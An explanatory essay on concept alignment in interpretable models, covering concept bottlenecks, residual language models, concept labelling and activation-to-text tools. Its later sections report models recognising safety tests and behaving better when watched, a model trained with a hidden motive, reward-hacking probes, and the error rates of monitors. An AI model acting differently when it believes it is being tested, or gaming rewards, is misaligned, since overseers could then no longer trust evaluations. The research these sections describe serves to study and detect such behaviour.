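Suppose the clinic's model refers patients according to the score 2 × size + darkness. Another model stores *u* = size + darkness and *v* = size − darkness, and calculates 1.5*u* + 0.5*v*. The two scores are equal for every photograph, so the models make the same referrals. Rewarding only correct referrals during training therefore doesn't favor the model whose variables have names.

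Marconato and colleagues make this point in general terms. If the layers that extract concepts are flexible enough, models with readable and unreadable variables can be equally accurate on both training and test data, so training needs some criterion besides accuracy to favour the readable ones. Researchers have tried requiring that few variables are active at once, that variables don't overlap, or that each one matches part of a training example. But if size and darkness are uncorrelated and equally variable, so are *u* and *v*, and a ban on overlap doesn't favour either model. The part of an example that a variable matches may also be an arbitrary mixture of foreground and background.

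A more direct method is to train the model on examples that someone has labelled with the concepts. Labelling costs money, and labels alone don't keep other information out of a variable.

### GlanceNets

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, made the first attempt to train a model explicitly for concept alignment. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a decoder tries to redraw the picture from them. Some of the numbers stand for named concepts, and a linear classifier predicts the label from these alone. The rest only help with the redrawing. Training maximises

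$$\log p(x \mid z) + \log p(y \mid z_J) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid y)\big) - \gamma\,\Omega(z, g),$$

averaged over the training pictures. Here *x* is the picture, *y* its label, *z* the list of numbers, $z_J$ the named ones and *g* the concept labels. The two logarithms reward good redrawing and correct predictions. The KL term keeps the numbers for each class close to a simple distribution, which encourages the variables to separate. Ω penalises named variables that disagree with the concept labels, and β and γ set the weights.

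For a single concept, with its label scaled to run from 0 to 1, the penalty is

$$\Omega = -g\log\sigma(z) - (1-g)\log\big(1-\sigma(z)\big),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and always rises. The penalty is lowest when σ(*z*) equals *g*. A variable that fits its labels perfectly therefore rises with the concept, as D2, the monotonicity condition, requires. But nothing guarantees the same fit on unfamiliar pictures.

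Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with ordinary concept bottleneck models on three image collections, with concept labels for 1% to 100% of the training pictures. GlanceNets were better aligned, as measured by linear DCI, in 13 of 15 settings and about as accurate in 14.

They then repeated an experiment on leakage by Mahinpei and colleagues. They trained models on only handwritten 4s and 5s, with one variable for each digit, and tested whether these variables could separate even from odd among the other eight digits. Neither variable should help with that. The leakage score was 2 × |accuracy − ½|, so guessing scores 0% and perfect sorting scores 100%. The ordinary bottleneck scored about 28%, so it sorted 64% of the digits correctly. The GlanceNet scored about 2%.

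The improvement came almost entirely from a safeguard that rejects unfamiliar inputs. A GlanceNet rejects a picture if the numbers encoding it are too far from those typical of every known class, or if the decoder redraws it badly. It rejected about 85% of the test digits, and each rejection counted as a random guess. Even if it had classified the remaining 15% perfectly, the leakage score would have been only 15%. Without the safeguard, leakage was about 30%, no better than in the ordinary model.

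A similar test used pictures of shapes that stayed in nearly the same place during training. When the shapes moved, leakage about their position was 80% in the ordinary model and 98% in a GlanceNet without the safeguard. With the safeguard, the GlanceNet rejected almost every test picture and leakage was negligible. So a GlanceNet avoids misleading explanations of unfamiliar inputs mostly by not answering. This is sensible in a clinic, but it would also leave some ordinary patients without an answer. Marconato and colleagues set the thresholds to accept 95% of the training examples, so the model would reject about one familiar picture in twenty.

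In their 2023 framework, Marconato and colleagues named two major downsides of GlanceNets. The models are built to recover the factors that produced the picture, whereas a user needs variables that match her own concepts. They also require a moderate but non-trivial number of concept labels, and getting these from the user was an open problem. GlanceNets also aren't designed for concepts that influence one another, such as the temperature and colour of iron.

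### Three premises turned into constraints

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, start instead from an imagined user who has a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how far each word applies to an object, and limited time to reason. Barbiero had earlier proposed inference equivariance, which leaves open how to build a model that satisfies it. The new theory turns three premises into conditions that a training program can enforce.

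The model must share the user's meanings. If she judges that a change makes an apple larger, the model's "size" must rise too. During training, the program takes pairs of objects that she has ranked and adds a penalty

$$C_1 = \sum \mathbb{1}\big[\Delta c^{\text{user}} > 0\big]\;\gamma\big(\Delta c^{\text{model}}\big),$$

where Δ is the difference between the two objects' scores, and γ is zero if the model's score rises and positive otherwise. If the doctor ranks one mole above another but the model gives them 0.6 and 0.7, the model pays.

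The concepts must also fix the output. If a change to the photograph affects none of them, such as a new background, the prediction must stay the same. The corresponding penalty compares the directions in which the input can change the output with those in which it can change the concepts:

$$C_2 = 1 - \frac{\|Q_c^\top Q_f\|_F^2}{\operatorname{rank}(\nabla_z f)}.$$

The columns of $Q_f$ and $Q_c$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span these two sets of directions. If the output responds to a single direction, $C_2$ is the squared sine of the angle between that direction and the space of concept directions. It is 0 when the concepts account for the output completely, 0.5 at an angle of 45 degrees, and 1 when they account for none of it.

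Finally, the user must be able to manage the reasoning from concepts to output. She chooses a family of rules she can handle, and the program describes it by a property its members share. For example, a linear rule's value at any point is the average of its values at equal distances on either side. For *c*², that average is *c*² + δ², where δ is the distance, so *c*² is excluded. If she chooses linear rules, the penalty $C_3$ is the size of the rule's second derivative, which is zero for straight lines.

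The three conditions can be added to training by minimising the ordinary prediction error plus $\lambda_1 C_1 + \lambda_2 C_2 + \lambda_3 C_3$, where the λs are weights. This works with any network but guarantees little. In a small experiment, Barbiero and colleagues imposed $C_2$ at one point of the input space, and the output came to depend on the concept near that point but not elsewhere. The alternative is to build the conditions into the architecture. If a predictor receives only concept values, its output can't depend on anything else, and a linear final layer can't square its inputs.

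Shared meaning, the condition closest to concept alignment, is harder to build in and has the weakest guarantee. Their design subtracts lower-ranked examples from higher-ranked ones in the model's internal space, then looks for a direction along which all the differences are positive. The proof covers only the pairs used to construct the variable, not new photographs. They acknowledge that building this condition in efficiently at scale is an open question, and none of the more than forty existing methods they compare does it.

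### How the monotonic condition differs from D2

Neither condition restricts how much a variable changes, so a "size" variable with the values 10, 11, 48, 49 and 500 satisfies both. Otherwise, Barbiero and colleagues' condition is mostly stricter than D2. D2 accepts a variable that always falls as moles grow, but Barbiero and colleagues require the variable to rise whenever the user's own judgement rises. They also require this for each comparison, whereas D2 averages over noise, so almost half of a variable's comparisons can be wrong.

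For a continuous concept, the condition also prevents the variable from mixing that concept with others. For example, if a pale mole and a dark mole are both 4 millimetres wide, any slightly larger mole must score above both, and any slightly smaller one below both. If the variable changes smoothly with size, the two moles must have the same score despite their different colours.

The new condition can miss leakage in yes-or-no concepts. For "fur", it requires only that every animal with fur scores above every animal without it. The leaky "fur" variable, which is 0.90 for cats and 0.95 for dogs, therefore passes, although it violates D1, the ban on mixing. The new condition can replace D2 for quantities, but a model with yes-or-no concepts still needs a separate test for leakage.

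### Small language models with a bypass

Barbiero and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They tested it by training five small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. All five had the same type of four-layer network and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Four predicted the next token using 623 concepts.

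Three of those four also had a residual, a part of the model that bypasses the concepts and carries other information to the output. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. They also altered concept values inside each model and measured how much its predictions changed.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
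|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 4.2 million | Reference | – |
| Concepts only | 4.9 million | More than 10 times the reference | Reference |
| Concepts plus unrestricted residual | 9.8 million | Within a small factor of the reference | About a third |
| Design based on Steerling | 6.1 million | Within a small factor of the reference | Weakest of the four |
| Concepts plus isolated residual | 6.0 million | Lowest of the four concept models | About two thirds |

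The model in the last row is Barbiero and colleagues' own design. Its residual follows two rules, isolation and consistency. Isolation means that the concept part trains on its own prediction error and the residual then learns to correct the remaining error, with no training signal flowing back to the concept part. Switching the residual off therefore leaves the model that training on concepts alone would have produced. Consistency means that overwriting a concept has the same effect on the output whether the residual is on or off.

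The design worked as intended in several respects. Changing a concept had the same effect whether the residual was on or off. Setting a group of related concepts to 1 instead of 0 more than doubled the probability of the associated tokens. Adding a residual didn't make the concept values less accurate.

The evidence for equal performance is weaker. According to the summary, such models match ordinary ones, but in the detailed results, residuals close "most of the perplexity gap". The new model also has 43% more parameters than the ordinary one. At 6 million parameters, it is still more than a thousand times smaller than a typical language model, so the result may not hold for larger models.

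### Is the trade-off really an artefact?

Barbiero and colleagues' own theory suggests a limit. If *Z* is the input, *C* the concept values, $\hat{Y}$ the best prediction the user can follow and *Y* the correct answer, then

$$I(Y; \hat{Y}) \le I(Y; C) \le I(Y; Z).$$

The concepts can't contain more information about the answer than the input does, and a simple rule may not extract all the information they contain. A model whose output depends only on an incomplete list of concepts must lose some information. With its residual off, the new language model had a perplexity in the same range as the concepts-only model's and more than ten times the ordinary model's.

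The residual recovers the lost accuracy by letting the full model's output depend on more than the concepts, which violates the second premise. Barbiero and colleagues still list their model as satisfying that premise, but this can be true only of the concept part, so only that part is interpretable.

In the doctor's example, the concept part computes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, below the threshold of 1.5, but the residual adds 0.3 and the model refers the patient. If the doctor overwrites "size" with 0.8, both the concept part and the full model's output rise by 0.2, as consistency guarantees. But if the mole really grows, the photograph changes, and the residual may change with it. If the residual fell from 0.3 to −0.2, the concept part would be 1.6 but the total would be 1.4, so the larger mole would get no referral. Consistency covers only changes to the concept values with the photograph held fixed,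 whereas the doctor asked about a mole that really grows.

The design still improves on an unrestricted residual. The doctor can see the concept part's answer next to the full model's, and a clinic could flag every case where the two disagree. The concept part also performs as well as it would alone, whereas in joint training the residual may fit the answers first, so that the model makes little use of the concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, instead penalise a model for relying on its bypass. They describe the trade-offs in such designs as inherent, though Marra also co-wrote the work that calls the trade-off an artefact.

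The size of the trade-off depends on the task. A pure bottleneck can be almost perfect if the concepts determine the answer, as when a model with variables for colour and shape has to find a red pill-shaped object in a computer-drawn scene. But no short list of concepts determines the next word of a story, and a longer list gives the user more to follow.

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has about 33,000 concepts learned from labels and another 101,000 learned without them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. This loss is modest, and some of it may come from training with less computing power rather than from using concepts.

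Barbiero and colleagues found that about 500 labelled concepts accounted for nearly all of what drives a next-token prediction in Steerling-8B ($C_2$ below 0.1), though their analysis left out the 101,000 unlabelled concepts. The written reasoning of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, accounted for little of what drove its predictions ($C_2$ above 0.8). Barbiero and colleagues concede that 500 concepts are still hard for a person to inspect, but keeping only the 16 most active ones made Steerling-8B's predictions worse.

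By the same standard, nobody could follow 623 concepts in the small language model. In the apartment-price experiment, people did worse with eight visible weights than with none. The language model still meets the third premise, because its final layer is linear and the condition for linear rules allows any number of concepts in the sum. A user could choose a stricter family of rules that allows only a few concepts, but the language models didn't have to meet that limit.

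No people took part in these experiments. An automatic pipeline chose the 623 concepts and labelled the stories, so the "user" whose meanings the model shares was software. Barbiero and colleagues argue that once the premises are fixed, whether a model satisfies them is a mathematical question and needs no user study. They are right, and they accept that claims about human predictions do need one. But which rules a doctor can manage, and whether the labels match what she means, are also facts about people.

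### Who supplies the concept labels?

Many recent concept bottleneck models get their labels from a vision-language model, which is trained on pictures paired with text. A researcher writes "the bird has a hooked bill", and the vision-language model estimates how well this fits each picture. This is far cheaper than paying experts, but the labels vary greatly in quality. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares them with human labels. On photographs of birds, the best labeller was right in 97% of the cases where it reported a concept, and it found 90% of the concepts present. On computer-drawn scenes, the best labeller scored only 32% and 30% on these measures, perhaps because such pictures were unlike its training data.

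Machine labels can also put cases in the wrong order. Barbiero and colleagues coloured a handwritten digit in increasingly strong shades of red and asked three vision-language models which of two copies was redder. The models' answers mostly differed from one another and were often wrong. For two of the models, the answer could depend on which copy came first. Yet the researchers recovered the order perfectly from the internal representations of one of these two, Moondream2. They did this without retraining, by comparing its representation of each picture with those of a few reference pictures sorted by redness.

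Expert labels can help a lot even when they cover only a small share of the pictures. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) combines them with a pretrained vision model. Its method estimates each concept in a new picture from labelled pictures that the vision model represents similarly, and estimates how uncertain the result is. The expert then labels the concepts with the greatest uncertainty. The table compares this method, using labels on 340 pictures, with the best of three machine-labelled models and with a standard bottleneck trained on all the human labels. The concept score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The task score is F1, where 1 is also perfect.

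| Pictures | Concepts: machine labels | Concepts: 340 pictures | Concepts: all labels | Task: machine labels | Task: 340 pictures | Task: all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn scenes | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Skin lesions | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Birds | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.69 |

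The face results show again that an accurate model doesn't necessarily have readable variables, since the machine-labelled model had the best task score and the worst concepts. The bird results show this even more clearly. The machine-labelled model with a task score of 0.67 named species almost as well as the fully labelled bottleneck, but its concept score was 0.45, slightly worse than chance, so the names of its variables didn't indicate what was in the picture.

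With 340 labelled pictures, the task score was about as good as with full labels, or better. Much of the large advantage on birds probably came from the vision model, since replacing it with an older one lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.80. Using fewer labels did reduce the quality of the concepts. On faces, the disentanglement score was 0.43, compared with 0.75 for full labels, so the variables mixed concepts more. On skin lesions, it was low even with full labels, at 0.28. The concepts there were seven types of lesion rather than properties such as size, so these results are little evidence of whether a doctor could follow a "size" variable.

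Labelling even 340 pictures with 112 concepts per bird takes 38,080 judgements, or about 53 hours at five seconds each. Debole and colleagues' method needs fewer, because people label only the concepts for which its predictions are least certain. But the labels came from existing collections, and if interpretability depends on the user, a dermatologist who uses a different threshold for "irregular border" needs her own labels.

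Marconato and colleagues suggested in 2023 that one could train a model on generic labels first, then adjust it with a small number of labels from the particular user, preferably for the concepts least aligned with hers. The method with 340 pictures comes close to this, but it selects which labels to request by the model's uncertainty. A model can assign high confidence to "irregular border" even when its concept differs from the doctor's, and the method would then never collect her label for it.

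## When is an explanation useful although the user cannot follow every change?

Marconato and colleagues concede that an explanation can be interpretable without perfect concept alignment, and that perfect alignment doesn't guarantee interpretability. They don't ask a clinic to collect each dermatologist's own labels for every value of every concept, which would take too much time away from treating patients.

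### How far can "every change" shrink?

Alignment may be approximate, because slight differences in meaning rarely disrupt communication. Marconato and colleagues let the acceptable amount of misalignment depend on the application. Suppose the "size" variable is again a tenth of the diameter in millimetres plus 0.3, and the model refers patients when it exceeds 0.75, so when the diameter is above 4.5 millimetres. If the doctor's guess at the variable is never off by more than 0.03, she can mispredict a referral only for moles between 4.2 and 4.8 millimetres. With diameters spread evenly from 2 to 8 millimetres, that is at most 10% of patients. If she can be off by 0.1, the range widens to between 3.5 and 5.5 millimetres, which covers a third of patients.

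The evidence that rough agreement is enough comes from conversations between people. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes two people who picture different apples, one red and sweet, the other green and tart, and still understand each other. The paper attributes this to their similar bodily, cultural and linguistic experience, and argues that machines, which lack that background, should meet a higher standard. Its examples include a classifier that learned to label snow as "wolf" from pictures of wolves in snow. If the wolves in the test pictures also stood in snow, this variable could match the human concept almost perfectly there and still miss a wolf in a meadow. A small average misalignment is therefore reassuring only for inputs like those used to measure it.

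Alignment also needn't hold for every concept. Marconato and colleagues imagine a model that judges whether apples are ripe. Its users need alignment only for the concepts that appear in its explanations, and possibly only for the values that occur there, such as red but not blue.

Users can have far less to learn if they only need to understand the changes that appear in explanations. Suppose the model has twelve concepts with five values each, and each variable depends on one concept. Learning what every change does takes 49 examples, one starting case plus four changes for each concept. If the explanations mention only colour, firmness and spots, and only three values of each occur, seven examples are enough.

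However, a reader will also think about values that the explanation doesn't contain. If explanations cover only "ripe" verdicts, green may never appear in them. But a grower who reads "ripe because red" will immediately wonder about a green apple, so the map has to be clear for green too.

A concept that no explanation mentions can also affect a concept that an explanation does mention. If the packing shed has always had the same lamps, the "red" variable may depend on the lighting without anyone noticing. The relaxed definition allows this because the light never varies. When the shed replaces its lamps, "red" shifts for every apple. Someone, not necessarily the grower, therefore has to keep checking whether new inputs fall within the range that the alignment covers.

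The number of concepts a person must understand also depends on how many explanations they read. A grower who asks about one rejected crate may see three concepts, while an inspector who reads ten thousand explanations will probably see all twelve.

### Aligned variables and confused users

Marconato and colleagues say that people may misread an explanation made entirely of aligned concepts because of inattention, confusion or information overload. They consider presentation about as important as content. The apartment-price experiment supports this view, since a note about the unusual apartment largely removed the harm done by showing the weights, without changing any of the variables.

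Marconato and colleagues leave the design of such interfaces to others. Their stated core message is that a lack of alignment can severely hamper communication, which is much weaker than saying that users must understand every change.

### Instruments that nobody could rebuild

People rely every day on instruments whose workings they couldn't reproduce. A nurse who uses an ear thermometer probably can't calculate a temperature from infrared radiation, and nobody expects her to.

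A user can anticipate a thermometer's reading without understanding how the device works, because the reading rises by a degree when the fever does. The map from temperature to reading is very simple, so the thermometer example doesn't count against requiring users to be able to follow every change.

The objection is more serious for instruments whose readings the user can't anticipate. Few patients could predict how a new drug would change their liver enzymes, but a blood test is still useful to them because laboratories have compared its results with known cases and doctors have some idea of how often it is wrong. Known error rates can make up for some missing understanding.

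### Turning a network's activity into text

A natural language autoencoder is a newer kind of instrument, which translates a language model's activations into ordinary sentences. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described it in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives an activation, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other reads only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards close reconstructions, with the score

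$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the paragraphs leave out 20 to 40% of the variation.

An explanation can get a high score without being true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the text the model was reading. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.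 However, a copy of the model read the explanations in this test, and a person might interpret the same sentence differently.

A user might be able to predict the theme of such a tool's report but not its wording, because the tool samples its text at random and can write a different explanation of the same activation each time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried predicting the theme in the case of evaluation awareness, meaning internal signs that a model is treating a conversation as a test. Nobody can observe this awareness directly, so they changed things that ought to raise or lower it.

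First, they compared tests with real use. The tool's explanations showed signs that the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts of real programming work, only two showed such signs, and both were conversations about designing tests. Next, they changed the model's activations using a vector associated with evaluation awareness. Adding the vector made the signs more common and subtracting it made them rarer on all six tests they tried. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic. The signs became rarer or stayed level on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

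This resembles the knob-turning of name transfer, but it establishes only the direction of a change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. They count a transcript as showing awareness if any of 50 sampled explanations shows signs of it, so the rate depends on how many explanations they sample. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of showing such signs by accident, checking 50 would flag about 40% of transcripts, while checking 10 would flag about 10%. The tool's developers also made the predictions themselves, and it is unknown whether other users could.

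### How the makers check the text

The explanations often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check accuracy only for claims about the input, which can be compared with the text, and not for claims about what the model was computing.

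Researchers edited the explanations and watched how the model responded. Given a first line about a man grabbing a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 normally completes the couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation suggested that the model had settled on this word before starting the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. They then steered the model in the direction of the difference between the two sets of activations. This redirected the rhyme about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

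Another edit gives better evidence. The model had been told that even numbers earn a reward, and when a user asked for an odd number, it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more common. The edit contained no odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making the model more likely to repeat the words in it.

A separate method can sometimes confirm what an explanation suggests. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanation tool's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the calculator. A technique that traces which internal features contribute to an output supported the same conclusion.

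Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states that the explanations can be wrong. Its researchers read them for themes and try to corroborate a finding by other means before they fully trust it. In an auditing exercise, AI agents had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. They succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it, but the agents' improvement doesn't tell us how much the explanations help people.

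In May, Anthropic considered the tool too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December the company was basing production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic still wants them because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring their written reasoning is less useful.

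In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (November 2026) trained a model to write example texts that strongly activate a given direction in another model. These examples are easier to check, because anyone with access to that other model can run it on them and measure the response. They activated 89% of the sparse-autoencoder variables that Feng had held back from training. This check establishes that the examples belong to the variable, but a reader still has to work out what they have in common, much as people did with photographs in the clicking experiments, and may get it wrong.

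These tools are therefore usually right about the subject but often wrong about the details. Users can use them to decide what to investigate, but shouldn't treat a single sentence of their output as a measurement.

### Machine knowledge without a human word

Marconato and colleagues treat a person's own concepts as understandable by definition, and want the machine's variables to match them. This requirement seems to exclude the most interesting variables from any explanation when a machine has discovered something that people have no word for. Rane and colleagues mention AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players using a move that the player said no human would have made. They consider such behaviour desirable when the aim is discovery.

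*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found that language models have a privileged set of internal representations that they can put into words and use flexibly in reasoning, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. That processing may contain many variables without names, though the finding doesn't show that people couldn't learn them.

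A chess experiment suggests that people can learn at least some of a machine's concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that distinguish the sequences of moves it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of the network could learn the corresponding concept from example positions, and if the direction was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

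Four leading grandmasters then took part in a three-phase study. They first solved chess positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied positions alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last phase than in the first, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points.

The evidence is limited. Each phase had only a dozen or so positions per player, so a gain of 6 points amounts to about one position, and without a control group, it is unclear how much of the gain came from practice. The selection also favoured teachable concepts, so the result is weak evidence about concepts that the weaker network couldn't learn. The grandmasters had to find the move, not predict the value of an internal variable. They may have learned to play more like AlphaZero without being able to say when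 the concept applies.

Still, the experiment resolves part of the objection. A person's vocabulary can grow, so a map that nobody can follow today may become simulatable after training. The requirement then excludes a variable only until its users have learned the concept.

New concepts would need names. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. To show that this is feasible, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent the new words. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

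Both of these are human concepts that the researchers taught to a machine. Teaching a machine's concepts to people is harder, because a word that works on the model may mean nothing to a person. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked models to explain the new words they had been taught. Some of the explanations contained "machine-only synonyms", which people see as unrelated to the new word but which affect the model in much the same way. So a coined word, like any other label, needs a test of whether the user can predict what the variable behind it will do.

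A word can be useful before anyone fully understands it. Rane and colleagues describe the psychologist Susan Carey's theory that children first learn some words as placeholders, which gradually acquire meaning. An explanation could use a coined word as a placeholder, provided readers know that it is one. A familiar word such as "size" is more likely to mislead readers, because they will assume they already know what it means.

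### Fixing a fault with numbers nobody can follow

Engineers can also use a variable without understanding most of it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing safety tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, it misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The subtraction reduced the problem but did not remove it.

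Such a vector is a long list of numbers, but people can use it without following each one. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers made similar vectors by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a matching prompt that announced a test.

However, the engineers did need to know what the vector was about and in which direction to push. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that signs of awareness fell steadily as they subtracted more of the vector, on the three tests that had enough awareness to measure. This is the monotonic relation that D2 requires, for one variable with one name. The engineers also had to consider whether the subtraction had damaged the model, since a damaged model may misbehave for other reasons. Subtracting random vectors of the same size can test this.

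Explanations did not have to be reliable to help researchers investigate a case of unwanted language switching. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the text from the natural language autoencoder mentioned the eventual language well before the reply began. In one, it mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

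After that, it hardly mattered whether each explanation had been accurate, because anyone could read the faulty examples. A wrong lead would have wasted some of their time. So this objection holds for debugging, as long as the explanation can be checked against something else.

### Different purposes need different parts of the map

An engineer debugging a model needs to know roughly what a variable concerns and how to test a suspicion. She can learn the rest by experiment. She also needs to check for side effects, because a change that removes one fault may introduce another. For example, correcting "tumour grade" can erase leaked information about whether a cancer has spread.

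Monitoring requires even less understanding of the variable, but much better knowledge of its errors. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that read a model's activations to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. Someone who acts on these alarms doesn't have to know how the signal arises. But suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains cheating, and a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million transcripts, it raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. An operator who doesn't know that most alarms are false will either mistake them for real cheating or start ignoring them all. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are so new that their limits are poorly understood, so operators often won't have such figures.

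Users also need to update their estimates of a tool's error rates when the tool changes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool that lists the concepts represented inside a language model, partly by discarding poor readouts and filtering out spurious words. The new version is more reliable, but someone who has learned how often the old one misses a concept can't assume the new one misses concepts at the same rate.

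A patient who wants to contest a decision needs to understand less of the model, but more precisely. Suppose the clinic refuses her a referral and the explanation reads "size = 0.74". She has to convert this to 4.4 millimetres, compare it with her own measurement, and know that anything above 4.5 would have led to a referral. If she measures 4.6, she has grounds to contest the refusal. She needs the map only for the concepts in her own explanation and for values close to hers, a kind of restriction that Marconato and colleagues allow. But an error of 0.02 would be enough to mislead her, whereas a patient with a reading of 0.50 could tolerate a much larger one.

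She also needs the "size" variable to contain only size. If it partly records which camera the clinic used, she may prove that her mole is larger than the model's figure and never discover the real reason for the refusal. She can't test for this with one photograph, so the clinic or an independent auditor has to do it for her. An explanation that is reliable only about its general theme wouldn't help her either, because she might devote her appeal to disputing a detail that the model never used.

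Learning a concept from a model requires a more thorough understanding of that concept than any other use of an explanation. A trainee dermatologist who wants to learn the model's concept of "irregular border" must eventually recognise it without the model's help, including in rare cases that few explanations mention. She needs to understand how the variable changes over its whole range and which other changes do not affect it, though she can ignore the model's other variables. Because a clear concept can still be medically useless, she also has to find out whether irregular borders in this sense are associated with disease.
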